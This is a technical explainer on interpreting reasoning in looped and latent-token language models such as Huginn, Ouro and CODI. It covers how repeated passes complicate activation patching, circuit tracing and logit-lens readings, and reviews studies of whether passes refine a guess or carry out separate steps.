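# Interpreting reasoning carried out over repeated latent passes

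## How a model refines a hidden state over repeated passes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each input token, runs the vectors through a stack of layers, and multiplies the resulting vector for the last token by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

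Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vectors they receive rather than replacing them, so vectors at different depths share roughly one format. The hidden state is the set of vectors, one per position, that one layer passes to the next. In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state passes through each layer once, so the number of layers limits the computation behind any single token.

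A model usually gets past the limit set by its number of layers by writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out as text before the answer. Each token it writes gets a fresh run through all the layers, but only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. Latent reasoning designs send back a vector instead. Some repeat layers before predicting a token, and others feed the final vector back in as if it were the next token.

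### Looped models

A looped model applies the same group of layers several times before it predicts a token, and one run of the group is a pass. The best-studied example is Huginn-3.5B, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained from scratch on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. A prelude encodes the prompt, a repeated group of layers updates a hidden state, and a coda turns the last state into a prediction:

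e = P(x)

h₀ ~ N(0, σ²)

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, e), for t = 0, …, r − 1

p = C(hᵣ)

Here x is the input text, P the prelude, F the repeated group, C the coda and r the number of passes. The state starts as random noise (second line), so all information about the prompt enters through e. In a step called input injection, F begins every pass by joining hₜ and e into a vector of double width, which a learned matrix shrinks back to the normal 5,280 dimensions. Geiping and colleagues adopted input injection and the random start because earlier work on small recurrent networks had found that together they stabilise the loop and lead it to the same end state from any starting point.

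The model stores eight layers, with two in the prelude, four in the repeated group and two in the coda. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each execution of a layer a virtual layer. With 16 passes through the repeated group, the hidden state goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 virtual layers. With 32 passes, it goes through 132, but the model still stores only eight layers. In the 16-pass case, virtual layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 63 are the same stored layer, with identical parameters (weight tying), applied to different states.

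Training varied the number of passes at random, with a mean of 32 and a long tail of much higher counts, and computed the loss only from the prediction after the last pass. To save memory, it backpropagated through at most the last eight passes. As a result, the model works at many depths. When allowed to write out its working, it solves none of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with one pass and 35 to 42% with 32 passes, depending on the scoring rule. For most tokens, the state approaches a fixed point, which another pass would leave unchanged.

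Ouro, the other main family, has a simpler design. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a whole transformer four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, which gives 96 virtual layers, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, which gives 192. Ouro has no prelude, coda or input injection. The starting state is the row of token vectors, and the update is hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ), so after the first pass, information from the prompt is available only to the extent that the state still carries it. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) call this design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop.

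Ouro's training also differs in a way that matters for interpretability. After each of its four passes, the model makes a full next-token prediction, and a small exit gate gives the probability of stopping there. The training loss is the average of the four prediction losses, weighted by those probabilities, plus a term that keeps the gate from putting all its weight on the last pass. Ouro's state after pass two therefore had to give a usable prediction, while training required this of Huginn's state only when the randomly drawn number of passes was two.

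*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares otherwise identical models trained with and without injection. In the layout with prelude and coda, injection raised the score on BBH, a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, from 48.3 to 54.9, and it helped with writing code to a specification. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 32.8 to 29.2, a loss of 18 problems out of 500. Huang and colleagues infer that repeated access to the prompt means the state doesn't have to store it, which fits the gains but does not explain the loss on mathematics.

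An ordinary pretrained model can be converted into a looped one. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) split pretrained models into blocks and trained them further as loops. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, they kept the first four as the prelude, removed the next six, looped the following eight and used the last four as the coda. They added Huginn-style injection and gradually raised the average number of passes. The conversion is possible because a transformer's layers already share a format, so a block can take its own output as input without producing nonsense. Given the same training compute, the looped versions of TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama outperformed the original models on mathematics with fewer parameters. Interpretability researchers can compare each looped model directly with the ordinary model it came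 from.

### Latent tokens

The second form of recurrence leaves the layers unchanged. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an example called Coconut. The model runs once through the question as usual, then uses the final hidden vector at the last position as the input for the next position, in place of a written token's vector. A vector fed back this way is a latent token. After a set number of latent tokens, a special marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

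No training data exists for latent tokens, since nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so Hao and colleagues trained Coconut with a curriculum. They began with GPT-2, a small older model, and problems whose solutions spell out every step. At stage k, latent tokens replace the first k written steps, and the loss covers only the text that remains. By the last stage, no written steps are left. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains latent tokens to help predict the text that follows, not to encode the steps they replaced. On ProsQA, a logic task that requires finding a path through a graph, Coconut beat the same model trained to write its steps. Hao and colleagues argue that one latent token can hold several candidate next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search.

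In mathematics, Coconut did worse than written reasoning. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed the curriculum, in which a failure at one stage carries over to the next, and replaced it with self-distillation. One model learns two tasks together. As the teacher, it is given the question and writes out the full solution. As the student, it is given the same question, produces six latent tokens and then answers. A third loss term trains the student's hidden state to be closer to the teacher's across all layers at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's state at that position already contains information from the written steps, through attention, so the student has to reach a similar state without them. Shen and colleagues removed the last written step from the training solutions because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it, and the state at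 the colon would hold little of the reasoning.

With GPT-2 on GSM8K, CODI solved 43.7% of problems, compared with 44.1% for the model that writes out its steps, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for a model trained to answer without intermediate steps. With Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between CODI and the model that writes out its steps widened to six points (55.6% against 61.6%).

Looped models and latent-token models both apply the same weights again to a vector those weights produced, without generating a word in between. A loop adds depth at every existing position, even the easy ones, and each pass replaces the previous state. Latent tokens instead add positions, which Coconut and CODI insert only between the question and the answer. Each latent token keeps its own place in the context, like a written token, so attention can reach it later. Both forms can also be combined with ordinary writing.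 Huginn and Ouro, for example, can produce a chain of thought while running several passes for each word.

### What builders gain and what disappears

The main attraction of looping is that it adds depth without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on adding 32 three-digit numbers. A one-layer transformer got 0% right, a twelve-layer transformer got 100%, and a single layer looped twelve times got 99.6%. Results on real text are more mixed, as the comparison by Huang and colleagues shows. All four of their models were trained on the same 336 billion tokens, and the looped ones here had no input injection. The scores are percentages.

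| Model | Stored layers | Virtual layers | GSM8K | MATH500 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shallow | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Ouro layout (28 × 4) | 28 | 112 | 55.0 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| Prelude, loop, coda (8 + 12 × 8 + 8) | 28 | 112 | 62.0 | 32.8 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary, deep | 112 | 112 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 38.8 |

The better loop closes over 90% of the gap between the shallow and the deep model on GSM8K, but only a quarter of it on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. Storing facts takes parameters, and repetition adds none. Zhu and colleagues measured about two bits of stored knowledge per parameter in both looped and ordinary models. Looping also saves memory but not arithmetic, since a looped model does about as much work per token as an ordinary one of the same unrolled depth. It is still worthwhile on hardware whose computing speed has grown faster than its memory.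 Interest has spread well beyond research models, and Raschka (2026) examines rumours that OpenAI's flagship is looped in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

Latent tokens reduce the amount of text a model has to write. CODI uses six latent tokens in place of a whole written solution, and answers about 2.7 times faster even when compared with writing the terse, equation-only solutions used in training. Builders of both kinds of model also cite bandwidth as an advantage. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of a written token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits. These figures don't show how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

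The same survey describes the change as the removal of a decoding step. A model that reasons in text transforms its state, decodes the result into a token and takes that token back in as input, while a latent model only transforms its state. The decoded token was a bottleneck, but it was also the only place where a person could read an intermediate result without special tools. Although written reasoning was never a perfect record of the computation behind it, latent steps leave no written record, so researchers have to recover what happened between question and answer from vectors.

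### One guess sharpened, or several steps

Whether the intermediate states contain reasoning that can be recovered depends on what the passes do. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out two possibilities for Huginn. Take the question "What is (9 + 8) × 2?". Under iterative refinement, an early pass already makes 34 one of the likelier answers, and later passes make it more probable. Stopping early would then give a rougher version of the final answer, and there would be no hidden argument to read. The other possibility is that the passes carry out separate steps, as a written solution would, so that 17 is present in the state first and 34 appears only after a later pass has doubled it. In that case, stopping early would leave the problem half solved, and the intermediate states would contain something like a chain of thought.

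A looped model can do the second. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped model with T passes can simulate T steps of written reasoning. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary training finds them.

Two results are evidence against the idea that passes normally work as reasoning steps. Lu and colleagues had Huginn answer GSM8K problems without written working. If passes could replace written steps, accuracy should climb as passes are added. It rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped rising, while the same model with written working reached 25 to 38%. Huginn had no special training in answering without working, so the test measures what a looped model learns from ordinary text rather than what it could be taught.

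Olszowiec and colleagues measured the first pass after which a model's top choice for each token of an answer never changes again. In six of the eight models they tested, including all four Ouro models, the top choice was final after the first pass for 76 to 89% of tokens. Most of the later change in the probabilities strengthened the existing top choice, as we would expect if the passes refine a prediction. These percentages overstate the case for refinement, because the tokens came from written-out answers, much of which is easy to predict. A few hard tokens could still depend on several steps without moving the average. In Huginn, by contrast, the top choice was final after one pass for only a third of tokens, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. If any of these models reasons in steps on a large share of its tokens, it is most likely Huginn.

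## What repeated passes do to feed-forward tracing

To find out whether a looped model refines one guess or works through several steps, researchers need to know which components produce an answer and on which passes they act. The well-developed tracing methods for ordinary transformers treat the model as a feed-forward network, where information goes through each component once on its way from input to output.

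### How tracing works in an ordinary transformer

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP at a particular position, with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the model holds this information. The test doesn't detect components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that make the model answer with a place.

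Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged. Ordinary transformers contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

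A patch normally affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one route, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to trace how the small model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

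y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path from input to output. Path patching gives each path its own copy of x. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ wrote, the researcher changes only the x inside the inner f₀ and checks whether y changes.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for one behaviour. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. It cuts each connection by feeding in the activation from a corrupted prompt, and leaves it cut if the output distribution shifts by less than a chosen threshold. For prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. The algorithm needs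 a directed acyclic graph, whose components can be ordered so that each comes after everything that feeds it.

Whole attention heads and MLPs often do several unrelated jobs, so attribution graphs use smaller units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied them to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A simpler version, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trains one transcoder for each MLP layer:

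z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and TC(x) approximates the MLP's output. The vector z has many more entries than x, but only a few are active at once. Each entry is a feature, and a person can often name what it responds to.

The transcoder never matches the MLP exactly. For the prompt under study, the researcher adds the difference, MLP(x) − TC(x), back in as a fixed vector called an error node. Error nodes feed later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one ends there. The researcher also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the divisors used in normalisation. With all of this fixed, the input to a feature t is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of an earlier feature s is

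A(s→t) = a_s · (d_sᵀ J e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s the direction s writes to, e_t the direction t reads from, and J the Jacobian between the two places in the frozen model. After the researcher prunes the weak edges, the graph is small enough to read. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues traced the answer "DAG" from features for the three words, through features that promote their first letters, to the output.

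The frozen substitute is built to give the same output as the real model, even if the two work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their internal workings match by changing features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

Patching assumes that an address, such as a given head in a given layer at a given token, picks out one event in the run. Path patching and ACDC also assume a graph of fixed length without cycles. Attribution graphs make both assumptions and also require a feature dictionary for each layer and a linear approximation that holds near the prompt. An ordinary transformer automatically satisfies the assumptions about addresses and graph length, but a looped one does not.

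### One address for every pass

When Huginn runs 16 passes, "the second layer of the repeated group" refers to 16 separate executions of the same weights. A researcher can draw the model as a folded or an unrolled graph. A folded graph has one node per stored component, so each node in the group stands for 16 executions. It also has an arrow from the end of the group back to its start, which creates a cycle and leaves ACDC with no order in which to visit the nodes. An unrolled graph has a separate node for each component on each pass. It has no cycles, and ordinary patching works on it as long as each patch specifies the pass as well as the component.

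Unrolling lets a trace treat each pass separately, but a component's weights can no longer show what it does on a particular pass. Because the weights are tied, any difference in a head's behaviour between passes must come from the states it receives, and that difference can be large. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) made the same frozen layers move either one step or two along a path by changing only the state that entered them. A researcher who finds out what a head does on pass 5 therefore still has to check what it does on pass 9.

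Weight edits are harder to confine to particular passes, since every pass uses the edited weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small looped transformers in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. They chose a band of passes, used gradients to find the rows of the MLP weights that mattered most during that band, and perturbed those rows. The damage built up steadily from pass to pass and was statistically identical inside and outside the band, whereas a specific edit would have concentrated it in the chosen passes.

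Even in ordinary models, knowing where a computation happens is a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing a stored fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that weight tying makes this gap between localization and editing a theorem, which slightly overstates the case. Tying guarantees that an edit is present on every pass, but its effect still depends on the state. An edit to a neuron that is active only on late passes would not affect the early ones. In their experiment, a gradient-based search did not find such an edit in small models, but a larger model whose states differ more between passes might allow one.

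Copying activations worked much better than editing weights. When Zhang and colleagues patched each module separately at chosen passes, they traced nearly all the flow of information between positions to attention in the first of the model's two layers. Researchers can therefore target a particular module at a particular pass, as long as they intervene on activations.

The same ambiguity affects methods that trace behaviour to training data. These usually score a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the behaviour. In a looped model, the gradient for a shared weight is a sum over passes, so an example that helps on one pass and hurts on another can have a total score near zero, which hides both effects. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) splits the usual score into one score per pass.

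### How much a pass does depends on training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the passes in an unrolled graph correspond to successive reasoning steps, with pass 1 as the first step, pass 2 as the second and so on. They used tasks where every intermediate result is known. In one task, the input is a list of reorderings of four objects, and at each position the model must output the single reordering equivalent to carrying out all those so far. The 24 possible reorderings form a group called S₄. A harder version, A₅, uses 60 of the 120 reorderings of five objects. The models had two or four layers and at most about 25 million parameters, and in the main experiments the loss covered only the output after the last pass.

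Models that learned these tasks solved the list from left to right. Each pass extended the solved stretch by a roughly constant number of positions. That number depended on how many passes the model had during training for a list of length n:

| Passes allowed in training | Speed needed to finish (positions per pass) | Measured speed, S₄ | Measured speed, A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
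| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

Across 23 models, measured speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed needed. Models trained with looser budgets were slower, though on easy tasks their speed did not fall below a minimum. For parity, which asks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, models always covered at least one position per pass. When Zhang and colleagues further trained A₅ models that covered one position per pass on a tighter budget, their speed doubled.

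Patching confirmed that these models compute in steps. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one pass and let the remaining passes run. This damaged only answers at later positions in the list, and the boundary between damaged and unaffected answers moved at the measured speed. But one pass could contain half a step or four steps, depending on training, and Wu and colleagues found that passes made different amounts of progress even within a single model. So even if Huginn reasons in steps, we can't determine how many it takes by counting its passes.

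Builders can't easily force a model's passes to match the steps of its computation. Zhang and colleagues tried revealing each item of the list only at its own pass, which forces the computation to be serial. Models trained this way learned parity but failed on the reordering tasks, including A₅, which only 8 of 22 runs learned from scratch even with the whole list in view. On the full set of 120 reorderings of five objects, models failed under the standard curriculum, but all ten runs succeeded after extended practice at combining just two reorderings.

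The left-to-right pattern also appeared on a public benchmark of running parities. Of four runs trained on 32 bits, two worked at 128 bits and none at 256. Zhang and colleagues did not test Huginn or Ouro. Ordinary text has no single requirement comparable to "n items in n passes", so the proportional rule may have no counterpart there. The weaker conclusion should still apply: weight tying doesn't determine how much work each pass does.

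### Why a patch on one pass can miss a vital component

A looped model can also undo a patch before it reaches the output. A single number is enough to show how. Suppose the state is x, and each pass halves it and adds a constant b:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + b

When each pass halves the state and adds b, the fixed point is 2b. If we add 1 to the state after pass 2, each later pass halves the change, so only 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, is left after pass 10. If b is instead 1 higher on every pass, the fixed point rises by 2.

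Say a component of the network writes b, with b = 1 and a starting state of 0. The effect of removing it depends on which passes the researcher includes:

| Passes on which b is set to 0 | State after pass 10 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.998 | – |
| Pass 3 only | 1.990 | 0.4% |
| Pass 8 only | 1.748 | 12.5% |
| Pass 10 only | 0.998 | 50% |
| All ten | 0 | 100% |

The component does the same thing on every pass, and there is no answer without it. Yet patching it on pass 3 alone has almost no effect, because later passes replace the lost contribution. This shows that the contribution on pass 3 is dispensable, not that the component is unimportant. In this linear example, the single-pass losses add up to the full loss, so a researcher could recover the total by testing every pass and summing. In a real network, nonlinearities and backups can make that sum wrong.

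The example resembles Huginn, where the encoded prompt enters on every pass, as b does here. Ouro has no such repeated input. If its passes shrank every difference between states, they would gradually erase information about the prompt, so some of the information it needs must lie in directions where differences shrink slowly or not at all. A patch along those directions can last. In the extreme case, with 1 in place of 0.5 in the equation, a change made after pass 2 remains in full after pass 10.

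Zhang and colleagues found that some models repair damage to their stored state and others don't, even when trained on similar tasks. They replaced the stored state at positions the model had already solved. In one A₅ model, later passes repaired nearly all the damage, leaving errors of about 2%. In three other models, the damage was 95 to 99% and permanent. They then copied the solved part of one input's state into a run on another input. A model that didn't repair the damage kept at least 97% of the copied answers, while the A₅ model returned to the correct answers for the input it was running on at 99% of positions. A weak patching effect may therefore reflect how a model stores a result rather than how much the model depends on it.

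Convergence also makes late passes uninformative. If the state has reached a fixed point, skipping any later pass leaves the output unchanged, the Jacobian is the same on every later pass, and any attribution graphs built from those passes match. Zhang and colleagues prove this for exact fixed points and give bounds for approximate ones. These results don't constrain what happened before the state settled, when all the useful computation may have taken place.

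Testing whether skipping one pass changes a model's answer can be misleading. In one study of 64 models trained on parity and on adding one to a binary number, all were perfect at the lengths they trained on, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Skipping one pass changed no answers on solved examples in any of the 50 models with enough examples to test, so the test did not distinguish models that had learned a general method from models that had not.

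Their alternative is to record the first pass after which the answer at each position stops changing, much as Olszowiec and colleagues did for tokens in language models, and to see how that pass number grows with input length. A constant number suggests a shortcut or refinement, while growth in proportion to length suggests serial work. A related measure is how much of a training-length input the model finishes solving within its passes. In groups of 16 models that differed only in random seed, this measure predicted success on longer inputs, with rank correlations of 0.83 for S₄, 0.90 for A₅ and 0.58 for parity. Similarity between successive states had correlations near zero for S₄ and parity, although it did separate good from bad A₅ models.

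### A graph with no fixed length

Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn so that users can change the number of passes from run to run, whereas an ordinary transformer has the same number of layers for every prompt. Huginn's unrolled graph grows with the number of passes. Its update doesn't depend on the total, so the first 16 passes of a 32-pass run are identical to a 16-pass run with the same starting noise, but they are further from the output. In the scalar example, a change made after pass 8 still has 0.4% of its size after pass 16, but only about 0.000006% after pass 32.

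A circuit can shift for the same reason. Suppose ACDC runs on the ten-pass scalar example with a threshold of 0.1. It keeps the contributions of b on passes 7 to 10 and cuts the earlier ones. With 20 passes, it keeps those on passes 17 to 20 instead because the run ends later, even though the component and its function are the same.

In trained models, extra passes can also change the answer. On lists of 32 items, one group of S₄ models in the study by Zhang and colleagues was 38% accurate with 4 passes, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. A circuit that explains the correct answers at 16 passes may not explain the errors at 48. Accuracy was close to its best when the number of passes was roughly the list length divided by the model's speed, but this rule works only if researchers can measure that speed.

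Patching between two runs also requires the researcher to decide which passes correspond. Matching passes by number may pair a finished computation with an unfinished one if one prompt is harder. Wu and colleagues found that attention patterns that produced correct answers in a fine-tuned Ouro model had no effect when copied from the wrong pass. Huginn also starts from random noise, so a careful comparison uses the same noise in both runs. Otherwise, the noise causes some of the difference in early passes.

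### What comes from depth alone

Some difficulties people associate with looping affect any deep network. Raschka describes looping as simply a way to reuse layers, and this description is right for several of the problems in tracing.

Reusing layers does not by itself increase the number of paths to trace. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) pointed out that information can go through or skip each residual block, a unit that adds its output to its input, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Huginn has 68 virtual layers at 16 passes. If each counts as one block, there are 2⁶⁸ paths, or about 3 × 10²⁰. No one can test them all, but a feed-forward model with 68 different layers has just as many. Input injection, which feeds the prompt in again on every pass, adds only about 7% to the total.

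The problem is also smaller than the raw number of paths suggests. In a 110-layer image network, Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid testing every path by naming a few they expect to matter and giving all the others the same substitute input.

Recurrence lets many different paths go through the same layers. Suppose the repeated group contains layer A followed by layer B. In an ordinary model, only one path goes through A and B and skips every other layer. With 16 passes, 256 paths go through A and B once each and skip everything else. In 136 of them, information goes through A first. In the other 120, it goes through B on one pass and A on a later one, which is impossible in an ordinary model. Describing the circuit as "A feeds B" doesn't specify which of these paths it uses.

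The linear approximation also fails in models without recurrence. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied small ordinary models with dictionaries that keep only the strongest features at each position. Removing one feature changed which features the next layer's dictionary selected in 74 to 89% of cases, but a standard attribution graph holds that selection fixed. More layers give more chances for this to happen, whether or not they share weights.

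Looping changes how a transcoder's errors build up. In the scalar example, where each pass keeps half the state, an error repeated on every pass adds up to twice its size. If each pass kept 90% of the state, it would add up to ten times its size. An error on a single early pass would fade away. Because the MLP is the same function on every pass, one transcoder could in principle serve them all, but only if it stays accurate on the different states each pass produces. *DifFRACT* (2026) has extended circuit tracing to diffusion transformers, which also run one network repeatedly.

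Frozen attention also limits attribution graphs of ordinary models. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it can't show why the model attended to that word. In a looped model, the same head can form a new attention pattern on every pass, and in the small models of Zhang and colleagues, attention was mainly responsible for moving results along the list. An attribution graph would treat those attention patterns as given, without explaining how they formed.

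| Difficulty | 68 different layers | Four layers looped 16 times, plus four others |
|---|---|---|
| Too many paths to test | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| Approximation errors grow with depth | Yes | Yes, and the same error can repeat on every pass |
| Attention patterns unexplained | Yes | Yes, with a new pattern for each pass |
| Other components mask a patch | Sometimes, through backups | Also through a return to the same fixed point |
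| One address covers several events | No | Yes |
| A weight edit acts at many depths | No | Yes |
| Graph length varies between runs | No | Yes |

One way to check this division is to compare a looped model with an untied model of the same depth. Zhang and colleagues trained a series of models with 12 virtual layers, using from one to twelve separate sets of weights. With the total number of parameters held equal, the fully untied model was the worst at extending S₄ to longer lists, and no model with three or more sets learned A₅. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary transformers learned to combine items in parallel on such tasks, rather than from left to right. If the traces of a looped and an untied model differ, the cause may be that they learned different algorithms rather than that tracing failed on one of them. Converted models like those of McLeish and colleagues allow a closer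 comparison, though training after the conversion can also change the algorithm.

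## Reading intermediate states with probes and vocabulary projections

Patching shows whether an activation affects the answer, but not what the activation represents. In the earlier example of (9 + 8) × 2, researchers need to know whether 17 appears in Huginn's hidden state before 34. The simplest ways to check are to convert the state after each pass into a list of likely tokens or to train a classifier to detect the number from the state.

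### Lenses and probes

The logit lens treats a hidden state h from partway through the model as if it were the last one. It rescales the vector with the model's final normalisation, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W_U norm(h)

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists findings from such readouts of ordinary transformers. For example, predictions sharpen gradually with depth, and multilingual models go through an English-like stage before they produce another language.

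In Huginn, the logit lens skips the coda. The coda lens includes it:

z = W_U norm(C(norm(h)))

After a complete pass, the coda lens gives the prediction Huginn would make if it stopped there. Partway through a pass, the lens feeds the coda a kind of state that the coda never received in training. Ouro has no coda, so the logit lens gives its real prediction at the end of each pass. As Olszowiec and colleagues point out, these end-of-pass readings need no approximation, whereas the logit lens in an ordinary transformer applies the output matrix to states it was never trained on.

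A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled hidden states. It multiplies a hidden state by a learned matrix W and picks the label with the highest score. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used probes with 50 labels, one for each value from 0 to 49, to look for intermediate results in CODI's latent tokens. A probe can find information stored in a format unrelated to words, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for.

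### Lu and colleagues on Huginn

Lu and colleagues applied both lenses to Huginn with 16 passes. Each question combined three one-digit numbers, and the prompt told the model to give only the final answer. Huginn answered 19% of 2,000 such questions correctly.

On 100 of the questions, they tracked the rank of the token that Huginn finally predicted, where rank 1 is the top choice. This rank tends to improve smoothly with depth in an ordinary transformer, but in Huginn it improved and worsened once per pass. With the logit lens, the token ranked well after the first three layers of the repeated group and badly after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked well only after the fourth. For one state after the fourth layer, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens produced 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2.

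Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output has an unusual format because it feeds both the coda and the next pass. The coda lens works there because the coda normally receives that output. This doesn't explain why the logit lens did better one layer earlier. A later study, however, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), used the logit lens on eight chat prompts to measure the probability of the token Huginn wrote next. That probability was highest after the fourth layer of each pass, although it averaged only 2 to 4.5% across the repeated layers. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so their results may be compatible, but we can't assume that the logit lens fails at the fourth layer on every task.

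To look for reasoning steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few passes, with the final result ahead. Around the sixth pass, the two swapped places in most examples, which Lu and colleagues could not explain.

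This is only weak evidence against hidden steps. The coda lens shows what the model would output, which should not be 6 here, so a state could contain 6 for use in the next step while the coda gives it a low score. Lu and colleagues also compared the two digits with "the", which is a poor comparison because every digit should rise once the state indicates that the answer is a number. Including an unrelated digit would have shown whether 6 rose because the model had calculated it. The curves are also averages over 67 questions, which could hide a consistent order if the steps came at different times.

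### Why other readings of Huginn look clearer

Two other studies found Huginn's states much easier to read. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, applied the coda after each of 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions and tracked the probability of each option. One question was how starfish are classified, given that they aren't fish. At first the probability was spread over all four options. It then shifted towards "fish" and finally moved to "echinoderm".

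Cui and Ye count a run as backtracking if one option leads for at least three passes in a row and another later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. When all the wrong options were plausible, 32% of runs backtracked. In 72% of those cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones, the predictions settled sooner. They report a 54% reduction in their abstract, but they measured 54% more passes for the harder version, so the easier one took about 35% fewer.

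They also report 34% higher accuracy in runs that backtracked and conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises its answers. The data don't establish this, because the comparison is between different runs, not the same run with and without a switch, and the new answer was correct only 52% of the time. If the 34% is a relative difference, the other runs were right about 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Refinement could produce the same curves if early passes favoured the option most associated with the question and later passes corrected some of those guesses.

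BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour research project, found similar changes on a few prompts. When Huginn added 732 and 359, the coda lens favoured "0" as the third token of the answer up to pass 22 and "9" from pass 23. The model's full answer, 1091, was correct, but it would have been wrong with only 16 passes. The project could not interpret the plain logit lens's output.

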